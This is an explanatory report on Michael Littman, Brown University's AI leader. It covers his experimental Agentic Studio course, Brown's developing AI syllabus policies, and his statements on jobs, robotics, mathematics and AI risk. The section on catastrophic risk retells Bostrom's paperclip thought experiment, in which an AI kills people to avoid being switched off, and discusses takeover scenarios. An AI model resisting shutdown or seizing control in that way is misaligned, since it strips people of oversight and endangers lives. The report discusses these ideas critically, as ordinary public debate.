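Littman had a chance to test some of these ideas in spring 2026, when he taught an experimental course called Agentic Studio with fellow computer scientists Kathi Fisler and Shriram Krishnamurthi. The course covered programming with AI agents, which write working software from plain-English descriptions. Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026) reports that about 80 students applied for roughly 20 places. Applicants needed to have taken at least one computer science course.

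Fisler gave two reasons for the course: employers would expect students to know how to use agents, and students with little experience could do "real damage" if they used them on research projects or for community organizations. The instructors did not yet know how to teach the subject and described the course as "a research project masquerading as a course." On the course page, Brown University's *Agentic Studio*, they explain that they rely on decades of experience that students lack and may not notice which parts of it they are using. Education researchers call this the "expert blind spot."

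The studio format came from art classes, where students learn by critiquing one another's work. According to Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies*, students spent about eight hours a week on assignments and another two reading their classmates' work and AI transcripts. They turned in transcripts of their AI sessions with their finished programs and kept journals about what they were learning. The department reimbursed them $20 a month for a subscription to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on condition that they gave it only low-risk data.

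The course had no exams. Programming, journals, code reviews and discussion counted equally toward the grade. The instructors checked the transcripts for signs that students were trying to learn how to work with an agent rather than asking it to do the assignment for them. This applied the idea of grading the process as well as the product, but it required a lot of reading. That may be manageable with 20 students and three professors but would be much harder in a large introductory course.

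The first project was a version of Tetris in which the pieces rise from the bottom of the screen. Students in one of Brown's classic introductory courses normally take more than a week to program ordinary Tetris, which AI can do in seconds. But Claude made mistakes on the upside-down version, probably because the ordinary game is a common programming exercise with many examples to imitate, while the reversed one is unusual. Later projects included a messaging app and a program that checks whether students have met the requirements for a computer science degree.

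Michael Pantano, a student, said the upside-down game "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. Another student, Advay Bajaj, found that code from Claude often did its immediate job but was so badly organized that it was hard to extend. Students could run into this problem because the course required them to add features to programs they had already built.

In code reviews, students had to explain and defend their decisions. Littman said the instructors asked them what they had contributed to each project, and that answering helped them see the value they added. Bajaj thought such reviews would be important in teaching with AI, because a student can easily submit generated code without knowing what it does.

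The evidence for these lessons comes from Brown's own news story about a small group of volunteers, only two of whom are quoted. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether these students learned more than they would have in an ordinary course. The two quoted students both concluded that there will always be a role for competent software engineers, but one semester with one generation of tools cannot establish that. The evidence better supports the idea that an assignment AI can complete in seconds may become useful again if the instructor changes it and makes students account for the result.

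Even this course banned AI for one purpose, writing reflections, because the instructors wanted to know what the students themselves had noticed. Any indication that a student had used AI for the written work would mean a grade of NC (no credit) for the whole course, although students could discuss exceptions beforehand, such as grammar help for non-native speakers. The penalty is severe, and "any indication" is a low standard of proof. The rule fits poorly with the committee's later advice to play down punishment and with Littman's own doubts about detecting AI writing.

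Fisler planned a different experimental course for complete beginners in fall 2026. Brown University's *Course design* appears to describe it. Students sometimes build things by hand and sometimes compare human and AI versions, and they read code as well as write it.

### From baseline rules to sample policies

Doyle did not immediately adopt the teaching committee's recommendation to publish baseline rules. In his letter at the front of the committee's report, he wrote that discussions in fall 2026 would consider whether Brown should move toward a baseline. He expanded the committee and asked it to draft sample policies in the meantime.

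Littman chairs the resulting Phase 2 Committee, with Ravit Reichman, an associate professor of English, as co-chair. Its published list of 15 members includes a dean responsible for the academic code but no students. The committee's charge, published by Brown University (2026), required it to submit sample policies in early August, ranging from "no AI" to full integration, so that the provost could release approved versions by August 18. The charge sets no date for deciding on a baseline.

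In Brown University's August 2026 interview, Littman said the samples came from syllabi already in use on campus. Some make clear that AI is not appropriate for the course, while others come from courses that explicitly explore AI tools. He also said it would be very hard for one campus-wide policy to define which uses are appropriate in each class. That is compatible with a baseline that instructors can replace, but it suggests that he expects individual courses to set most of the rules.

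Ewing's course and Agentic Studio are at opposite ends of the range. If both assigned the same small program, Ewing's students would have to write it for homework without AI, and Ewing would have to look for signs of a violation in the code. Students in Agentic Studio would have an agent write it and hand in a transcript, which would give the instructors a record of how the work was done. But the transcript would cover only the sessions a student submitted, so the instructors would still have to trust their students.

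The Sheridan Center for Teaching and Learning offers the AI Policy Explorer for instructors who don't want to adopt sample wording. An instructor ticks which AI uses to prohibit and which to allow, and the tool assembles draft wording to edit. Many of the allowed uses come with advice on what students should do to protect their learning and academic integrity. The instructor can also choose "no AI use" or "varies by assignment."

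This level of detail has advantages over the three options that some universities offered early on: no AI, limited AI and full use. An instructor may want to allow help with debugging but not with summarizing a reading, and students could not tell that from the label "limited AI". Instructors still have to decide what a course is for, and the committee encouraged them to think about their learning goals and assessments before using the tool.

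Instructors can share their selections anonymously with the committee, which plans to present the patterns in campus discussions. The committee could use these data to see which uses instructors most often want to prohibit and to decide what a baseline should contain. But the data will come only from instructors who use the tool and agree to share, and some may select a policy without adding it to a syllabus.

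### Students and the fall 2026 consultation

Doyle's announcement on the Brown provost's website invited faculty, students and staff to discuss whether Brown should have a default policy and what form it might take. The editorial page board of the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, had already called for an AI literacy requirement, AI teaching assistants and clear guidance for first-year students in *Brown must foster AI literacy* (2025).

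A requirement would be difficult to reconcile with the Open Curriculum. Doyle called the curriculum a "double-edged sword" in the August 2026 interview, because students can choose how deeply to engage with AI, but the university has few chances to make sure everyone encounters it. The committee's proposed AI literacy label for courses would help students who want to learn about AI but would not reach those who avoid it.

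Some students want less AI in their education. Littman said many had told him they feared being forced to use a tool that might be harming their cognition. In the Cogut Institute for the Humanities' *I Think It's Bad for My Brain* (2026), two juniors skeptical of AI said they had joined a campus reading group to understand it better. One of them, Chelsea Long, still had no ChatGPT account and said that many of her friends in computer science "have to use AI for class." The other, Anika Kotapally, had refused to use it in high school and first tried it in 2026.

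Long's remark suggests that students in some majors may already find AI hard to refuse. However, neither student claimed to speak for others, and the interview was for an oral history separate from the consultation.

### What other universities have done

The University of British Columbia's approach falls between Brown's voluntary samples and a university-wide default. Since September 1, 2026, every syllabus there has had to state how students may or may not use generative AI in submitted work, according to UBC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language*. Instructors still choose the rule. At Brown, such a requirement would address the missing policies that worried Doyle, though instructors could still comply with a vague statement.

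Harvard College's dean, David Deming, gave more direction on content. *This Year I Believe We Must Act* (Urundul and Binyamin, 2026) reports that he emailed students on the first day of classes to suggest a "barbell approach," with AI allowed in some areas and prohibited in others. He also proposed replacing take-home exams. Ewing makes a similar division between homework and projects within a single course.

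MIT's leaders asked their committee to propose an AI use policy, among other tasks. The committee concluded that the faculty also needed to address deeper questions about the structure and value of an MIT education. One of its eight principles is "no one size fits all," and its report includes sample syllabus policies for unrestricted, limited, required and prohibited AI use. Brown's committee took a similar view of course rules but focused more on what should happen when an instructor sets none.

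The best evidence on how course rules change over time comes from a small private university that required guidance for each assignment on whether AI use was prohibited, permitted or required. In *From caution to adoption*, researchers coded more than 3,300 of its syllabi and found that the share of courses with a blanket ban fell from 57% in fall 2023 to 23% in fall 2025, while the number that required AI use rose more than fivefold. The policy may have encouraged instructors to replace blanket bans with more specific rules, but AI tools also improved and spread over those two years, so the figures alone cannot show how much of the change was due to the policy.

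## Littman's public statements on AI's abilities and risks

Littman made his main earlier statement on the risks of AI jointly with 16 other people, in the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100, a project hosted by Stanford University that reviews the field every five years, published the report in September 2021, almost four years before he took up his post. Littman chaired the panel that wrote it, and almost half of its members were social scientists.

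AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) says that losing meaningful control over AI becomes more concerning as systems grow more capable and society relies on them more. It covers that risk in a few sentences and mostly discusses harms that were already happening, including hidden bias and "techno-solutionism," the belief that AI can cure any problem. Its example of hidden bias is a health-services algorithm called Optum, which used patients' expected costs to estimate how much care they needed. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average after controlling for medical need, so the algorithm was biased against them even though its designers had excluded race.

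*New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the announcement from AI100's host institute, Stanford HAI, states that the panel "does not envision" superintelligent machines taking over the world. This goes further than the chapter, which neither predicts a takeover nor rules one out.

In AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the panel listed independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge, which it no longer is. The panel also suggested that the dominance of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, might be ending, but that didn't happen. It expected AI to remain very far from human abilities unless it was more tightly coupled to the physical world, and Littman still argues something similar.

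### "Not as bad as you think"

On August 27, 2025, eight weeks into the job, Littman told Brown University that his standard answer to people who ask whether they should be concerned about AI is "it's not as bad as you think." He added that some of it is bad, but not in the extreme way the press sometimes describes.

Littman made similar points before taking the post, in Info-Tech Research Group's April 7, 2025 podcast *AI Expert Dr. Michael Littman*. He thought people were adaptable enough to cope if they worked out how to fit AI to what they care about. He wanted the public to be "appropriately wary," because blind enthusiasm would cause harm and too much fear would waste the benefits.

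Nobody can really test Littman's standard answer, because it depends on what the listener already thinks. It would give the same reassurance to someone who expects human extinction and someone who expects only minor harms such as bad essays. His more specific claims are easier to check.

### Entry-level jobs

In the August 2025 interview, Littman said companies were already slowing entry-level hiring, and that chatbots seemed particularly well suited to the work companies expect from new hires. He concluded that institutions like Brown need to help graduates "leapfrog" those positions and contribute at a higher level from the start. He also expected employers to demand more of everyone, while AI automated parts of their work.

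Later evidence fits the first part of this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is the pattern Littman described. But the report names AI only as a possible cause, and its totals cover all white-collar work, so they don't measure how much of the shortfall is at entry level or due to AI.

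In April 2025, Littman told Info-Tech Research Group that for the foreseeable future AI tools would be much better at supporting workers than at replacing them. Such support could still reduce hiring, since a tool that makes an experienced employee faster may leave the employer with less reason to hire a junior one.

Littman's remedy of teaching students more advanced skills also has limits. People learn in their first jobs how an organization works and what it cares about, and a university would struggle to teach the habits of a workplace its students haven't joined. Littman said in the April podcast that AI systems couldn't yet learn the way a newcomer does, by picking up a fact or a process and still knowing it six months later. Preparing graduates better also doesn't create more senior positions, so the plan could work well for Brown's graduates without doing much for young workers in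 general.

### Why robots learn more slowly than mathematicians

Littman made his most detailed technical argument on October 29, 2026, well after taking the post, in his interview with Scallan. It comes from reinforcement learning, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Producing an answer isn't enough for learning. If the answer to a problem is seven, a system that announces "seven" must also experience some consequence of being right or wrong.
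2. Good results then make the system more likely to repeat a decision, and bad ones make it less likely.
3. Present methods need an enormous number of such experiences. Littman said a system has to have seen "almost all possibilities" before it decides reasonably well.
4. Mathematics can supply them. An AI system writes a proof, a check shows whether the proof is correct, and developers train the system on the result.
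5. A home can't supply them nearly as easily. A robot has to act in real time, and every home has its own special cases. Littman said companies were trying to solve this with warehouses full of robots gathering data, but that this approach "just doesn't scale."

Littman concluded that more examples alone won't be enough and that "there has to be something else," though he didn't claim to know what it is.

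As a hypothetical example, a computer that checks one proof a second can check 86,400 a day. A robot that takes five minutes to clear a table can do so at most 288 times a day, so it would take 300 robots to produce as many results as one computer. Someone would also have to reset the table each time and replace any broken dishes.

Simulation is the obvious way around this, because a simulated robot can practice quickly without breaking anything. But it helps only as far as the simulation resembles real homes, and a designer is most likely to leave out the special cases Littman worries about.

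In April 2025, Littman recalled asking the person who first taught him machine learning why nobody in the field had foreseen what predicting the next word could achieve with enough data and computing power. The answer was "we just didn't believe it." Researchers could be underestimating scale again with household robots. However, language models learn from text that people had already written, while somebody still has to produce most of the data for household robots.

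### The results of late 2026

The mathematical results support the fourth step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. If easy checking makes learning easier, one would expect this kind of progress in mathematics, although a list of solved problems can't show how a model learned to solve them.

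The same results count against Littman's August 2025 remark that the technology was "still not showing deep insight," although he thought its broad competence made it a powerful tool. He was describing the systems of that summer and didn't define insight, but by late 2026 the remark is hard to defend for mathematics. Someone could reply that AI found the proofs without insight, by searching and checking on a huge scale. But then insight matters less than the remark implied, because AI can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics without it.

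Littman may well have changed his mind about mathematics. In October 2026, he said AI lacked the kind of creative leaps animals make as they find their way around the world, and a proof about prime numbers has little bearing on that.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), released 12 days after Littman's interview was published, is more relevant. It reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. This shows that a robot running Google DeepMind's models can do useful physical work outside a laboratory, which is progress in an area Littman described as very far behind.

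Success on a production line doesn't settle whether a robot can cope in any home. A production line repeats the same task with a known range of parts, and it's easy to tell whether a part is in the right place. In those respects, a factory is more like mathematics than like a kitchen. A 96% success rate also means one failure in every 25 attempts, which might be tolerable for car parts but not for hot pans. A robot that worked reliably in homes it had never seen, after training on an amount of data that companies can afford to collect, would seriously challenge Littman's argument.

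### Directing computers without programming

Littman is more hopeful about what chatbots can do for people who can't program. In an undated interview after his return to Brown, he told Ocean State Media that computing empowers people because a machine can carry out what they want. Programming languages, which are exacting and hard to learn, kept most people from using that power. Chatbots let them describe a task in ordinary words.

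In the April 2025 podcast, Littman cautioned that programming remains hard even without the brackets and commas, because people still have to work out what they want and explain it clearly. He said that in his own research, people with programming training wrote better plain-English instructions for another person to follow than people without it. He gave no figures, and people who choose to study programming may already be better at organizing a task. If the training does explain the difference, chatbots make syntax less of a barrier and make the difficulty of explaining what one wants more visible. He thought "prompt engineering," or phrasing requests to AI, would eventually become a matter of expressing oneself clearly.

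*The ‘Littman Test’* (Potarazu and Knoop, 2026) draws on a podcast the two columnists recorded with Littman. The column appeared on September 17, 2026, more than a year into his post. He suggested that people ask themselves whether they could defend a decision they had made with a computer's help, and called "the computer told me to" a terrible defense. The columnists turned this into a three-part test: the person responsible should be able to explain the decision, defend the reasoning and accept responsibility for the outcome.

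This is in slight tension with his hopes for non-programmers. Someone who can't read code can ask a chatbot for a program that sorts job applications, but may be unable to explain why it rejected a particular person. They could still test the program on cases where they know the right answer, which would be more than enough for a shopping-list program. Using a program is much harder to defend when its decisions affect somebody else, and Littman's question doesn't settle how much understanding a good defense requires.

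### Catastrophic risk

Littman argued against the idea of an AI takeover long before he took the post. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, published on January 29, 2015, he called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity "purely science fiction." He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an "intelligence explosion" in which programs reach human-level intelligence, improve themselves extremely rapidly and end up far beyond human control.

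Littman's first objection was that faster computers require materials, money and factories as well as ingenuity, and that physics limits how fast a transistor can work. His second, from the theory of computation, was that most problems people associate with intelligence are NP-complete. Proposed solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. He wrote that people get by with simplified mental models of the world and give up accuracy in return.

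The first objection is a good reason to expect an explosion to be slower than the word suggests. The second is weaker, because a machine could use simplified models too, and better ones than ours. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is NP-complete in general, but that didn't prevent the results of 2026. His example of factoring large numbers was also poor, since nobody had shown factoring to be NP-complete and most specialists doubted it.

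By April 2025, before his appointment, his tone had changed. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he definitely didn't want to call the fear of an AI takeover irrational, and that a takeover was possible in principle. He fairly summarized the case for concern, saying that humans may not be that much more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet the chimpanzees' survival depends on what humans decide. That comparison weakens his 2015 argument, because a machine would need only a modest advantage in intelligence to take over, not unlimited intelligence.

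He nevertheless thought people shouldn't get very worked up about it. He recalled a 2016 workshop at New York University where he thought those warning of an imminent threat were "overplaying their hand" to attract attention, and were less certain when he talked to them in detail. He also thought playfulness helps researchers solve hard problems better than fear does, which may be good advice but doesn't bear on how likely the danger is.

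Littman also told Baek a story based on Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The system reasons that people might switch it off, so it kills them, then turns their bodies and eventually the whole planet into paper clips. In July 2022, Littman wanted something for his bare office walls at the NSF and asked the image generator DALL-E for a globe made of paper clips. It produced only a picture. Brown's computer science department reposted Baek's article in June 2025, shortly before Littman became associate provost. The story is a joke, and the behavior of an image generator that doesn't make plans or run factories is little evidence about how a system that does would behave.

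Littman appears to have said very little in public since July 2025 about catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest remark is in *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a summary of a podcast by Amii, a Canadian AI institute. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said, adding that people are in charge. Amii posted the summary on September 16, 2025, without a recording date, so he may have said this before he became associate provost. He could have meant that people are responsible for what they build, or that programs can't escape human control. The second is a much bigger claim, and the summary doesn't make clear which he meant.

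### Federal policy

In February 2025, while he still worked for the government, Littman spoke to Baek about the changes under President Donald Trump, who had just revoked the Biden administration's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI development. Littman said that work his agency had spent about two years following up on was "more or less taken off the table." He described his days as "nonstop whack-a-mole" and said a hiring freeze meant the agency couldn't replace him when he left. He still expected AI to remain a priority for the new administration.

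These comments are about disruption at a research agency, and Littman didn't say which rules he thought AI companies should follow. In April 2025, he hoped the National AI Research Resource, then a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power and data, would become fully funded. He compared it to the large telescopes that astronomers share, and wanted academics to keep pace with companies that can afford much bigger experiments.

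The clearest statement on regulation with Littman's name on it is still that of the 2021 AI100 panel, which concluded that governments would have to make their regulatory systems more responsive to the speed of AI development. Littman doesn't appear to have said publicly since July 2025 what such regulation should contain.
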